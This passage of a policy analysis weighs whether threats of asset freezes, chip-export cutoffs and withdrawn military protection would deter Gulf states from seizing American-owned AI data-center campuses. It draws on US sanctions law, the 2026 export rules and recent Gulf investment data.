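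Hidden holdings could explain much of the gap between the official $1.3 trillion and the Arab Center's $2 trillion. But they are weaker hostages than visible holdings. Before Washington could freeze the Emirati part of a Luxembourg bank's account in New York, it would have to identify that part, and it might need the bank's help. An owner who feared a freeze could also move assets into such an account without selling them. Direct investment is harder to disguise in the statistics because SelectUSA assigns it to the owner at the top of the corporate chain.

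### The wartime reviews of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026. Iranian strikes and the blocking of the Strait of Hormuz sharply reduced the Gulf states' income. On March 11, a Gulf official told Reuters that three of the four largest Gulf economies were reviewing their sovereign investments around the world. The options included selling assets and reversing pledges. The UAE's foreign ministry replied that there was "no change to investment plans," and a Saudi source said much the same about the Public Investment Fund.

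Saudi Arabia and the UAE reduced their Treasury holdings by nearly $17 billion that month. But Semafor reported that Saudi Arabia's total foreign reserves rose to a six-year high of $497 billion, so a shortage of cash does not fully explain the sales. By May, the UAE's holdings were back up to $118.6 billion, almost their February level, while Saudi Arabia's had fallen from $160.4 billion to $140.3 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Major Foreign Holders of Treasury Securities*. Saudi Arabia still held more than it had a year earlier.

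The bigger change came in April, when the governor of the Public Investment Fund announced that it would cut the foreign share of its portfolio from 30% to 20%. If the fund stays at $925 billion, it would hold about $90 billion less abroad. It could also get partway to the target by investing more at home instead of selling foreign assets. Patterson considers the change more structural than a reaction to the war, and it applies to all foreign countries, not only the United States. It still leaves less Saudi wealth for Washington to freeze. A government preparing for a seizure could bring money home in the same way, under an ordinary development plan, without alarming anyone.

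Gulf funds nevertheless made more deals during the war. According to Hancock (2026) in Fortune, the five biggest spenders invested almost $26 billion from March to May, a faster average pace than in the previous five years. Only Qatar's fund slowed. Most of the money went to developed markets, but the Saudi fund put $6.1 billion into emerging markets and $2.4 billion into developed ones.

Arab Center Washington DC argues that Gulf states cannot use their wealth to pressure Washington, because pulling it out would hurt their own funds more than the American economy. The Gulf states hold only 2–3% of US Treasury securities. This limits their leverage but supports the hostage argument, because a good hostage is one that the giver would find painful to withdraw. Foreign assets also become more valuable to a Gulf government in a crisis because they keep earning income when oil exports stop.

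The war is only a partial test, because Gulf governments could still borrow cheaply and had little need to sell at a loss. A ruler who expected a freeze would be far more willing to accept that loss, since the alternative would be losing access to everything.

At the end of 2026, there is no public sign of a mass withdrawal, and Emirati officials are still promising to invest more. The Treasury's next detailed survey, covering June 2026, is due in February 2027.

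### Hosts with little to freeze

Most countries that might host an AI campus have no sovereign wealth on the Gulf scale. India's residents and government held $257 billion of American securities in June 2025, compared with $333 billion for the UAE. This comes to less than $200 per person in India and about $30,000 per person in the UAE. Long-term Treasury bonds made up $211 billion of India's holdings, and a large part of these were probably the central bank's reserves. Freezing them would hurt, since a central bank uses reserves to support its currency and pay for imports in an emergency. But they are easy to move. India's Treasury holdings fell from $235 billion to $181 billion in the year to May 2026, without any dispute over a campus.

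Malaysia held $91 billion of American securities, enough to pay for about three gigawatts at Abu Dhabi prices. Kenya and Armenia, which have attracted plans for AI data centers, held $6 billion and $1 billion. Freezing all of Kenya's holdings would tie up a fifth of the cost of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, and freezing all of Armenia's would tie up a thirtieth. Deterring either country from seizing a large campus would therefore depend almost entirely on the threat of losing future chips or American protection.

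## Would Washington really freeze a partner's assets?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have enough money in the United States for a freeze to hurt them badly, and American law would let a president impose one within hours of a seizure. It is much less certain that a president would want to, because a freeze would also hurt Americans.

### How a freeze works

The president's power to freeze foreign assets comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Congress passed in 1977. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, the president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes largely from abroad. The president must also declare a national emergency, notify Congress immediately and publish the declaration in the Federal Register. The president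 can then block the transfer, withdrawal or use of any property within American jurisdiction in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. Banks and fund managers have to leave the blocked assets where they are.

Congress does not have to approve a freeze. IEEPA requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance," which leaves ample room to act first. The president must renew the emergency every year. Congress can end it by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and as of January 2024 no emergency had ended without the president's assent. By then presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA, and these lasted about nine years on average. The oldest, declared over Iran in 1979, was still in force, so a Gulf ruler could not count on a freeze expiring soon.

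In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not allow a president to impose tariffs. The ruling leaves the power to freeze assets intact, and the majority cited blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the act allows. But the ruling takes away a moderate punishment of the kind Schelling recommended, such as a quick tariff on Emirati aluminum. A president can still keep a freeze small by limiting it to one fund, one company or one sheikh's accounts.

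### Why confiscation is harder

The original act let a president freeze foreign property but not take ownership of it. Congress added a narrow power of confiscation after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A president can use it only when American forces are fighting in armed hostilities, or after another state or its citizens have attacked the United States. The president must also determine that the property's owner planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. The Congressional Research Service found only one apparent use of this power. In March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, President George W. Bush took ownership of the Iraqi government's frozen assets, and the occupation authorities spent most of the $1.9 billion on Iraqi salaries, pensions and ministries.

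A decree nationalizing an AI campus would not meet these conditions. If soldiers stormed the site, a president might call it an attack on the United States, but the argument would be weak if G42 owned the buildings and nobody was hurt. Congress could pass a law allowing confiscation, as it did in 2024 for Russian state assets. Without such a law, Washington could freeze Gulf assets for years but could not confiscate them.

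This limit should reassure Gulf investors because it leaves a president little reason to invent a breach, which Williamson feared the holder of a hostage might do. But the campus's owners could not simply collect compensation from the frozen funds.

### What the owners could do in court

The owners could sue, but the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 (FSIA) presumes that foreign states are immune from lawsuits in American courts. It makes an exception for claims over property taken in violation of international law, for example without fair compensation. The exception applies only if the property, or something the state received in exchange for it, is in the United States in connection with the state's business there, or if a state agency that does business in the United States owns or operates the property.

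Chips seized in Abu Dhabi would still be there, so the case would probably depend on who ran the campus afterward. If a state company that does business in the United States took it over, the owners might be able to sue that company. If the army kept it, they might have no case under this exception. If G42 locked American tenants out of Stargate UAE, the tenants would lose only contract rights, so they would probably have to rely on a separate exception for commercial activity.

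Lawsuits over seized assets are very slow. In 2010 Venezuela nationalized 11 drilling rigs belonging to the Oklahoma company Helmerich & Payne, which sued the following year. SMU's *Petitions and applications docketed on May 06, 2026* (2026) lists a new appeal to the Supreme Court in the same dispute. Venezuela's state oil company invoked the act-of-state doctrine, which stops American courts from questioning a recognized government's official acts on its own territory. AI chips would be worthless after 15 years of litigation, even though a drilling rig might still be useful.

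Owners with an arbitration agreement have an easier route, because the FSIA has an exception for enforcing arbitration awards. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted jurisdiction over two cases in which investors in Crimea are trying to enforce awards worth more than $252 million against Russia, according to *Russia Asks High Court To Review Jurisdiction In Crimean Expropriation Cases* (Mealey's, 2026). Microsoft's arbitration clause with G42 could be valuable, although it binds G42 and not necessarily the Emirati state.

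Even a plaintiff who wins may not get paid, because the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA) separately protects much of a foreign state's property from creditors. The protection is especially strong for reserves that a central bank holds for its own account, and weaker for commercial property. An American court has ordered the sale of the oil refiner Citgo to pay Venezuela's creditors, and an affiliate of Elliott Investment Management submitted the winning bid of $5.9 billion. But the sale will need the Treasury's approval however the appeals turn out, according to Mondaq's *Sovereigns in the Spotlight*.

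Sovereign immunity limits what courts can do with a foreign central bank's assets, but it doesn't stop the president from freezing them. The UAE's central bank could prevent creditors from seizing its Treasury bonds and still be unable to sell them if the president had blocked the sale. Afghanistan's central bank has been in that position since 2021.

### The Afghan reserves

By 2021 Afghanistan's central bank had more than $10 billion in assets, including about $7 billion of reserves in the United States, according to Justice Initiative's *Use of Afghanistan’s Foreign Reserves to Satisfy Judgments Against the Taliban*. The Treasury blocked the bank's assets on August 15, the day the Taliban entered Kabul.

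In February 2022 President Joe Biden divided the Afghan central bank's frozen reserves into two halves of $3.5 billion. He set one aside for the Afghan people, and his administration later moved it to a Swiss foundation that the Taliban do not control. The other half stayed in New York while victims of the September 11 attacks pursued it in court. Ahlman (2022), in *Biden's Decision on Frozen Afghanistan Money Is Tantamount to Mass Murder*, accused Biden of crushing the Afghan economy with its own people's money. The division was not legally a confiscation, but the central bank still lost control of its reserves.

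Victims of terrorism and their families hold about $17 billion in judgments against the Taliban. A 2002 law on terrorism insurance lets them collect from the blocked assets of a terrorist organization and its agencies. They argue that Afghanistan's central bank became a Taliban agency when the Taliban took it over. The Second Circuit rejected their claim in *Havlish v. Taliban* in August 2025. Reuters' *September 11, embassy bombing victims cannot seize Afghan bank assets* (2025) reported that the court found the bank immune under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act. On the terrorism law, the court considered who controlled the bank when the Treasury froze the money, not later events.

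The full appeals court voted eight to five in March 2026 not to rehear the case, according to an article on a transnational litigation blog, TLB's *Havlish v. Taliban* (2026). The victims then petitioned the Supreme Court. In October, Iowa and 29 other states filed a brief supporting them, according to 1430 KASI's *Iowa Leading Coalition of States Demanding 9/11 Victims and Families Receive Frozen* (2026). The blog's case page, TLB's *Havlish v. Taliban*, listed the petition among those to watch in November. The $3.5 billion has been frozen in New York for more than five years.

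The Afghan case leaves little doubt that a president can freeze a central bank's reserves overnight and keep them frozen for years. It also suggests that frozen money attracts American claimants, who make returning it politically harder. That should alarm a Gulf ruler, but it could also make a seizure harder to reverse, because a host that doubted Washington could return the money would have less reason to return the campus.

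The freeze on Afghan assets is much weaker evidence that Washington would freeze a partner's assets. The United States had fought the Taliban for 20 years and did not recognize their government. The sum was also small, and no large American company depended on Afghan investment.

### Which Americans would a freeze hurt?

The leading American AI companies have taken a great deal of Gulf money. The table draws on Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (June 2026) and earlier reporting by Semafor. Where the table gives the size of a funding round, Gulf investors supplied only part of it. The exact size of most stakes is not public.

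| American company | Abu Dhabi | Qatar Investment Authority | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX, including the $6.6 billion round of October 2024 | None listed | None listed |
| Anthropic | MGX; Mubadala, through shares once owned by the failed crypto exchange FTX | "Significant investor" in the $13 billion round of September 2025 | None listed |
| xAI, since merged with SpaceX | MGX, including the $20 billion round of January 2026 | Same $20 billion round | Humain, $3 billion |
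| Databricks | MGX, in a $10 billion round | None listed | None listed |

Saudi Arabia also has indirect stakes. Sanabil, a subsidiary of the Public Investment Fund, has put money into several venture capital firms that invest in AI, including Andreessen Horowitz and Founders Fund.

After a freeze, these companies would keep the money they had already received but lose the next investment, which could be large. Phenomenal World cites reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has been trying to raise $50 billion or more from Gulf funds since early 2026.

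Companies with a Gulf majority owner would have a more immediate problem. The Treasury generally treats a company as frozen if frozen owners hold at least half of it. A freeze on Mubadala could stop GlobalFoundries, which supplies chips to the Pentagon, from operating, and a freeze on the Public Investment Fund could do the same to Electronic Arts. The Treasury could prevent this by licensing both companies to keep operating. This would make a freeze much less harmful to Americans, but officials would have to prepare the licenses quickly.

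Patterson examined how a fall in Gulf investment would affect the American economy. She was writing about the effects of the Iran war in 2026, not about a freeze, and she expected investment to shrink rather than stop. The big cloud companies would have to borrow more to build data centers when investors already worry about their debts. When Meta announced a $30 billion debt issue in the fall of 2025, its share price fell by more than 20% in a week, according to Bloomberg data she cites. Because these companies make up so much of the stock market, she thinks their troubles could hurt other shares and then consumer confidence.

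Fund managers would also lose fees. The Public Investment Fund put $20 billion into a Blackstone infrastructure fund and has partnerships with BlackRock and Goldman Sachs. Patterson sees no obvious replacement for Gulf money because other large sovereign investors, such as Japan's, Norway's and Singapore's, have different strategies or less to invest.

A freeze would stop new investment from the host much more abruptly than the war did. But it would also prevent the host from dumping its existing shares and bonds, so it might do less damage to prices than a panicked withdrawal. If Washington froze only Emirati money, Saudi and Qatari funds could keep investing, though the freeze might well make them hesitate.

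The American government would have little trouble borrowing without the host, because the Gulf states hold little of its debt. The greater risk is that other foreign governments would decide their dollar reserves were unsafe. Washington's freeze of Russian reserves in 2022 already gave them reason to worry, but Russia had invaded a neighbor. Freezing a close partner's assets over a commercial property would worry many more of them, unless they saw the seizure of an AI campus as being as exceptional as an invasion.

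### The Saudi threat of 2016

In 2016, Saudi Arabia reportedly threatened to pull its money out of the United States before an American court could freeze it. Congress was considering the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act, which would make it easier for families of September 11 victims to sue the kingdom. In April, The New York Times reported that Adel al-Jubeir, the Saudi foreign minister, had told lawmakers his country might have to sell up to $750 billion in Treasury securities and other American assets if the bill passed. Al-Jubeir later said he had been warning about a loss of investor confidence, not making a threat.

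Many economists doubted that the kingdom would go through with such a sale, because it would have badly hurt the Saudi economy. The figure was also hard to verify. A month later, the Treasury published Saudi Arabia's holdings of Treasury securities separately for the first time, and they came to only $117 billion.

President Barack Obama vetoed the bill, partly because he feared that other countries would pass similar laws against Americans. In September Congress overrode the veto by 97 to 1 in the Senate and 348 to 77 in the House, the only override of his presidency. Saudi Arabia never carried out the mass sale. Its holdings of Treasury securities had fallen during the year, but low oil prices were already draining its reserves, and the holdings had begun to recover by December.

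The episode is some evidence that Gulf wealth cannot buy off Congress when a powerful group of American victims is on the other side. But voting for the bill carried little political risk. It let families sue but did not freeze any assets, so members of Congress did not have to explain losses to American companies or pension funds.

After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018, the Trump administration froze any American assets of 17 Saudi individuals but not those of the Saudi state. Patterson describes only a pause in the two countries' growing financial relationship. Khashoggi lived in the United States and wrote for The Washington Post, so this restraint suggests that Washington would be reluctant to freeze a partner's assets. But the killing, unlike the seizure of an AI campus, did not deprive an American company of property worth billions of dollars.

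### The president's family and Emirati money

Shortly before Trump's second inauguration, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial for $500 million, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Phenomenal World. World Liberty is a cryptocurrency company led by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. In May 2025 it announced that MGX would use its digital dollar token to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. World Liberty stood to earn interest on the dollars backing the token.

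Just Security points out that the Commerce Department approved large chip exports to G42 after the purchase, and suggests that the family's ties to Tahnoon may have helped the UAE win its favorable export rule in July 2026. The timing does not prove that the money influenced either decision. The administration had other reasons to help the UAE, including its vocal support in the Iran war.

World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had any part in the sale of the stake, and it denied any connection to the chip approvals. Trump told reporters that he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business. The White House has said that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that he has no conflicts of interest.

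These ties matter to deterrence even if the denials are true, because pA is the host's estimate of the chance of a freeze. As national security adviser, Tahnoon would presumably help decide whether to seize a campus. If he thought his investments gave him some protection, he would consider a freeze less likely. He would also risk a personal loss, since a freeze on his assets would include his share of World Liberty. The freeze probably wouldn't extend to the company itself, because a 49% stake is just under the Treasury's threshold.

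This source of doubt may be temporary. Trump's term ends in January 2029, when much of the Abu Dhabi campus may still be unfinished. Just Security expected Congress to scrutinize the deals more closely if control changed hands in the November 2026 midterms, which the Democrats won. A president suspected of favoring the Emiratis might even feel pressure to punish them harder.

### How likely is a freeze?

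People who doubt that Washington would act can point out that a freeze would hurt the United States too. AI companies and fund managers would lobby against it, and they have easy access to the White House. The host might also offer compensation, which would let a president call the seizure a commercial dispute. In the spring of 2026, according to Patterson, the Treasury was reportedly discussing emergency dollar support for some Gulf governments, so officials were thinking about keeping these countries solvent rather than punishing them. The United States might also need the host's air bases while it was considering a freeze.

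The opposing view is that the seizure of a large campus would be unlike any earlier quarrel with a Gulf partner. It would give a foreign government some of the most valuable computers in the world, perhaps with American employees still inside the campus. The companies that had lost their chips would lobby for a freeze, though some of them also rely on Gulf investors. OpenAI, for example, would have to weigh its computing power in Abu Dhabi against its relationship with its shareholder there. A president who did nothing would look weak to voters and encourage other host countries to seize campuses too.

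Washington would also have a practical reason to freeze the assets before negotiating. The host could begin moving its money as soon as it took the campus, so a president who waited might find little left to freeze. A temporary freeze would keep the money in place, and Washington could lift it if the host backed down. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government assets ten days after militants took the American embassy in Tehran, and a fund could sell a lot of Treasury bills in that time.

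Some kind of freeze seems more likely than not if soldiers take a large American-owned campus by force. It seems much less likely after a nationalization with compensation, and very unlikely if the host only puts pressure on the operator. In all of these cases, a partial freeze would be more likely than a freeze of everything the host owns. These are judgments, since no partner has ever seized an AI campus.

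Using a single probability, pA, of losing a single sum therefore leaves out the chance of a smaller freeze. The invented example used a 20% chance of losing $150 billion, for an expected loss of $30 billion. If the host instead sees a 10% chance of a complete freeze and a 50% chance of a smaller one that costs it $40 billion, its expected loss is $15 billion plus $20 billion, or $35 billion. The threat deters slightly more than before, even though the host thinks a complete freeze is half as likely.

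Congress could raise pA by passing a law in advance that required a freeze of a set size after any seizure. Congress has directed presidents to use IEEPA before, according to the Congressional Research Service. But sanctions laws often let the president waive the penalty, and a host that believed it had friends in the White House would expect a waiver.

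## How much does the host depend on future American chips?

Stopping a delivery is much simpler than freezing an asset. Washington would not have to touch anything the host already owns, and no American company would lose a Gulf shareholder. The threat to stop deliveries suits AI chips especially well because better ones replace them within a few years. A host that seized a campus would have the machines inside it but could expect no more deliveries.

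### Why the next delivery matters

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy give AI chips a lifespan of three to five years. Chips can still work after that, but they do less than newer ones for the same electricity. The GB200, which does the work of about 2.5 H100s, came out roughly two years after the H100. If chips kept improving at that pace, after four years a seized chip would do about a sixth as much work as a new one.

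How much the loss of future American chips would hurt the host depends on what it wants to use AI for. It could use aging chips for years to run government services or surveil its own citizens, but it could not keep up with the leading AI developers. A seized campus would lack spare parts and software support, and its owners might be able to disable it remotely. These problems reduce the gain from seizure (G) and are separate from the loss of future chips (C).

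If chips are delivered regularly, the host always has something left to lose, though each shipment matters less as it accumulates more chips. The overlapping classes in Schelling's Russian kindergarten have the same effect of ensuring that there is always something to lose.

### Licenses and investments before July 2026

A year after restricting chip exports to China, the United States extended the rules to the UAE and other countries because it feared that China would obtain chips through intermediaries, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). From 2023, companies needed a license to sell advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Biden's officials slowed approvals while they worked on global caps, though they issued some licenses for the UAE near the end of his term.

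The restrictions did change Emirati behavior, but less than it first appeared. Under the threat of losing chips, G42 promised to cut its ties with the Chinese technology company Huawei, which cleared the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft. It also sold its investments in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, but Lawfare points out that control of those investments passed to a new fund that Sheikh Tahnoon also controls.

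The Trump administration at one point planned to approve the sale of about 100,000 chips a year to the UAE and later raised the figure to 500,000, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). Some officials thought the United States had received too little in return, especially on China.

Even so, the first licenses took five months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalize its American investments first, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*. In October 2025 the Commerce Department approved several billion dollars' worth of chips for projects in the UAE. These went to American customers, including Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025), and none went to G42. The UAE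 had agreed to match the value of the chips dollar for dollar with investments in the United States.

In November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. G42 had wanted 100,000 a year. Humain had said earlier the same day that it planned to buy 600,000, so it was approved for less than 6% of that number.

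These delays are good evidence that Washington would stop deliveries after a seizure. Officials kept chips from a friendly government for months because it had not finished its investment plans, which is a much smaller offense than seizing a campus. But the host also learned from the delays that it might not get the chips even if it behaved well, which weakens the threat.

If the UAE keeps to the matching arrangement, each shipment of chips to Abu Dhabi also adds to the Emirati money that Washington could freeze. The UAE reaffirmed its commitment to the arrangement in July 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

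### The rule of July 10, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, then moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a favored category that includes traditional American allies in Europe and Asia. By default, this would have ended the license requirement for advanced AI chips throughout the UAE, but the Bureau kept the requirement for all but a list of approved recipients, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register.

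| Recipient in the UAE | License needed for advanced AI chips? | Expiry of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | None |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud computing company | No | April 6, 2027, unless the Bureau gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | None |
| MGX | Yes, but the Bureau intends to review applications favorably | Not applicable |
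| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Yes | Not applicable |

The exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user of the chips are on the list. Other companies can ask to join it, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved recipient can buy.

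G42 and Core42 have to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again. The rule does not define the phrase, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Read literally, a note to the list ends their approval on that date even if they have become U.S. companies, unless the Bureau issues a notice extending it. The Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan in *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026).

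No other country in the Middle East, including Saudi Arabia, has a comparable exemption, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Humain therefore still needs licenses. Its October 2026 plan with Nvidia involves about 27,000 chips, with large-scale installation due to begin in mid-2027, according to Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026). Buying from AMD instead would not free Humain from American control, because AMD needs the same permission. Saudi Arabia may eventually get a similar exemption. Just Security expects it to ask for one, and Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to serve as the template.

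By November the main pressure for change was coming from Congress, where lawmakers were trying to add several chip-control bills to the annual defense policy bill. Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive gave them new arguments, though NPR reported his return less than two weeks later. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called on Congress to pass the bills, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, also wanted chip controls in the defense bill. But according to Hancock's article, Congress has limited direct power over export licenses, which the executive branch issues.

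### Did Washington give away its leverage?

Just Security argues that the administration gave up control over computing power, perhaps one of the most valuable American assets in foreign policy, and received very little in return. The criticism is strong if the goal is to win new concessions, because officials who want G42 to drop a Chinese supplier can no longer delay its license application until it does.

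To deter a seizure, Washington does not need to hold back chips in advance, as long as the host believes that deliveries would stop afterward. The Commerce Department could stop them quickly by withdrawing the July rule without advance notice or public comment, because a 2018 law exempts export controls from those steps. The department issued the rule the same way, and it took effect four days before its official publication.

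It could also act against one recipient at a time. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* that the United States trusts most countries in group A:5 as states, whereas the UAE's special access depends on American vetting of particular organizations. Officials could remove G42 from the list of vetted organizations and leave the Emirati health ministry on it. Restrictions on dangerous users also still apply despite the exemption, so the department could instead add a company to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organizations. Either step would be a small punishment of the kind Schelling favored.

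The rule did weaken the threat in one respect. Chip shipments used to stop if officials did nothing, but now they continue until somebody decides to stop them, and a president who wanted to avoid a quarrel could put off that decision. G42 is the exception, since its access will lapse in April 2027 if the Bureau does nothing. A host planning a seizure could also first order as many chips as Nvidia would sell it. American officials would have less warning than they did under the earlier licenses, which came with reporting requirements.

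But the rule may also have made the threat more effective by making the host more confident that good behavior will bring it chips. The probabilities in this example are invented, and the $40 billion loss of chips comes from the earlier example. Suppose that before the rule the host saw a 90% chance of losing its future chips if it seized the campus and a 40% chance of not getting them even if it behaved. Seizure would add 50 percentage points to the risk, for an expected loss of $20 billion. If the rule reduced the two chances to 80% and 10%, seizure would add 70 points, for an expected loss of $28 billion. The host would then have more reason to leave the campus alone, even though it would be less sure of punishment.

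A government that can buy chips freely also has less to gain by taking them. Once the Abu Dhabi campus is complete, the American companies' share could reach 2 million chips. CEO Insights India's *U.S. Authorises Export of Advanced Semiconductors to Saudi and UAE* put the value of 35,000 Blackwell chips at about $1 billion, or about $29,000 each. At that price, 2 million chips would cost about $57 billion. If the UAE could buy them itself, seizing them would save it only that money and perhaps a long wait, however valuable the computing power turned out to be. The wait could matter a great deal in an emergency, because Nvidia could not deliver 2 million chips at once.

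The deterrent depends on the UAE keeping its access to American chips. If a later administration withdrew the rule because of Emirati ties with China, the UAE would have no future American chips left to lose by seizing the campus, and the campus would be the largest supply within its reach. Cutting off chips over a lesser dispute would therefore remove the deterrent and make a seizure more tempting.

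That is a realistic danger because the rule is politically fragile. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked it and called for Lutnick to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC article republished by ChinaTechNews.com. The criticism focused on the Trump family's business with MGX. The Senate Banking Committee cited an estimate that the dollars backing the family's digital token could earn $80 million a year, of which the family would be entitled to about $30 million. If Emirati rulers thought the next president would end their access to American chips in 2029 whatever they did, the threat would do little to deter them by the end of 2028.

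### Could the host get computing power elsewhere?

After a cutoff, a substitute supplier would have to replace only G42's 100,000 chips a year, not the whole Emirati quota. It could therefore weaken the threat of a cutoff even if it made far fewer chips than Nvidia.

China is the obvious alternative supplier. In mid-2025 Huawei was offering customers in the UAE a few thousand Ascend 910B chips, already a generation old, and remote access to better systems in China. According to The Star, Huawei had won little business. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, thought the competition was a reason to sell American chips faster, while other officials took the small offer as a sign that Huawei had few chips to spare. Lawfare's article supports the second view, since it found that export controls on chipmaking tools limited the number and quality of Chinese chips.

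If "a few thousand" meant 5,000, Huawei would have to offer 20 times as many to match G42's yearly share, and its chips would still be weaker. But these reports date from 2025, and Chinese production may have grown a great deal since, so they are poor evidence about a cutoff in 2028.

Chinese demand for American chips is more recent evidence of whether China could supply the Gulf. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). In November the Financial Times reported that Washington had approved sales to Chinese companies, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). Chinese companies that still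 want American chips probably cannot get enough good ones at home, so China would probably struggle to send 100,000 a year to the Gulf. However, American sales to China could free some Chinese chips for export. Beijing might also accept a shortage at home to win over a state that had just broken with Washington.

The host could also try to buy American chips through third countries. The Bureau enforces its license requirement for the most advanced chips only in certain groups of countries and for companies whose headquarters or parent companies are in places such as China. Morgan Lewis reports that the administration told Congress in July 2026 that it no longer plans to replace Biden's global caps, so buyers in many countries can import chips without a license. Sending those chips on to an unapproved user in the UAE would break American law. Smugglers might manage a few thousand, but 100,000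 a year would fill many server racks, and American officials would be looking for them.

Renting computing power abroad would be easier. The July rule controls where chips go, and a customer can use a data center in another country without moving any hardware. The Emirati investor MGX has already increased its investment in a Paris data center whose main customer is the French AI company Mistral. Emirati companies could keep renting if Washington stopped only the chip shipments, but many foreign providers would probably turn them away if it also imposed financial sanctions.

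If a host seized a campus because it wanted control, renting computing power abroad would be a poor substitute for American chips. The host would have replaced American companies on its own soil with a foreign provider that could cut off its access, and the provider's government might side with Washington. Remote access to Huawei's systems has the same problem, except that the host would depend on Beijing.

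### How large is the loss, and how likely?

G42's 100,000 chips a year would cost about $2.9 billion at $29,000 per chip. TechInformed reported that the preliminary deal with the UAE would run at least through 2027 and could be extended to 2030. With the extension, G42 would buy 400,000 chips from 2027 through 2030 for about $11.6 billion.

The host would lose less than the full value of the chips, because it would also avoid paying for them. If the computing power were worth twice its price, C would be about $11 billion. For C to reach the $40 billion in the invented example, the chips would have to be worth about four and a half times their price. That could happen if AI became central to the Emirati economy. C could also be that high if the UAE planned to buy far more than G42's original share, as the July rule allows. But deliveries to G42 have been so slow that Emirati officials may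 not expect every promised chip to arrive.

The host would also lose the chips that American companies had planned to install there, along with the rent, electricity sales and jobs the chips would have brought. This part of the loss would be nearly automatic, as in Raub's simplest game. The US government would hardly need to order Microsoft, for example, to stop sending new servers to a building that soldiers had just seized.

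A cutoff might not last, though. The United States tightened its chip controls on China and then began to loosen them in 2026, even though it considers China its main rival. An Emirati ruler could reasonably hope to negotiate renewed access to chips within a few years. If he put the chance of a cutoff at 90% but expected it to last only two of the next four years, a $40 billion loss would shrink to about $20 billion. The expected loss would then be $18 billion, compared with $32 billion in the original example.

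The chance of some cutoff (pC) is still probably higher than the chance of an asset freeze. Nvidia and AMD would lose a customer, but they could sell the chips to someone else as long as demand exceeded supply. The companies that had lost their campus would support a cutoff, and the Commerce Department could impose one without declaring an emergency. A pC of 80% or 90% seems reasonable after an armed seizure. After a nationalization with compensation, a cutoff still seems more likely than not, though it might be short.

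Withholding chips is also the only one of the three threats that Washington could plausibly use against a host that merely pressured an operator. Officials have already delayed shipments over unfinished investment plans. They could easily delay shipments to Saudi Arabia by leaving its license applications unanswered. To delay shipments to the UAE, they would now have to remove a company from the list or wait until G42's approval expires in April.

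## Does American military protection deter a host from seizure?

In the invented example, American protection was worth $200 billion and the chance of losing it was 10%. Nobody can measure either number directly, but recent events offer some evidence. Israel bombed Qatar in September 2025, and Iran has attacked the Gulf states since the end of February 2026, so Gulf rulers now know much more about what American protection does for them.

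### What Washington has promised

No Gulf state has a treaty that obliges the United States to defend it. The table includes Qatar, which is a smaller AI host than the other two but has the strongest American promise of protection.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| American forces | Personnel at Emirati military sites | Wider access rights since November 2025 | Al Udeid, the largest American base in the region |
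| Arms bought through Washington | More than $33.5 billion from 1950 to 2023 | Nearly 300 tanks and future F-35 fighters in the 2025 deals | $26 billion in active sales |
| Official status | Major Defense Partner | Major non-NATO ally | Major non-NATO ally |
| Public promise of defense | None | None | Executive order |
| Could a president withdraw it alone? | Yes | Yes, with notice to Congress for the ally status | Yes, with a new order |

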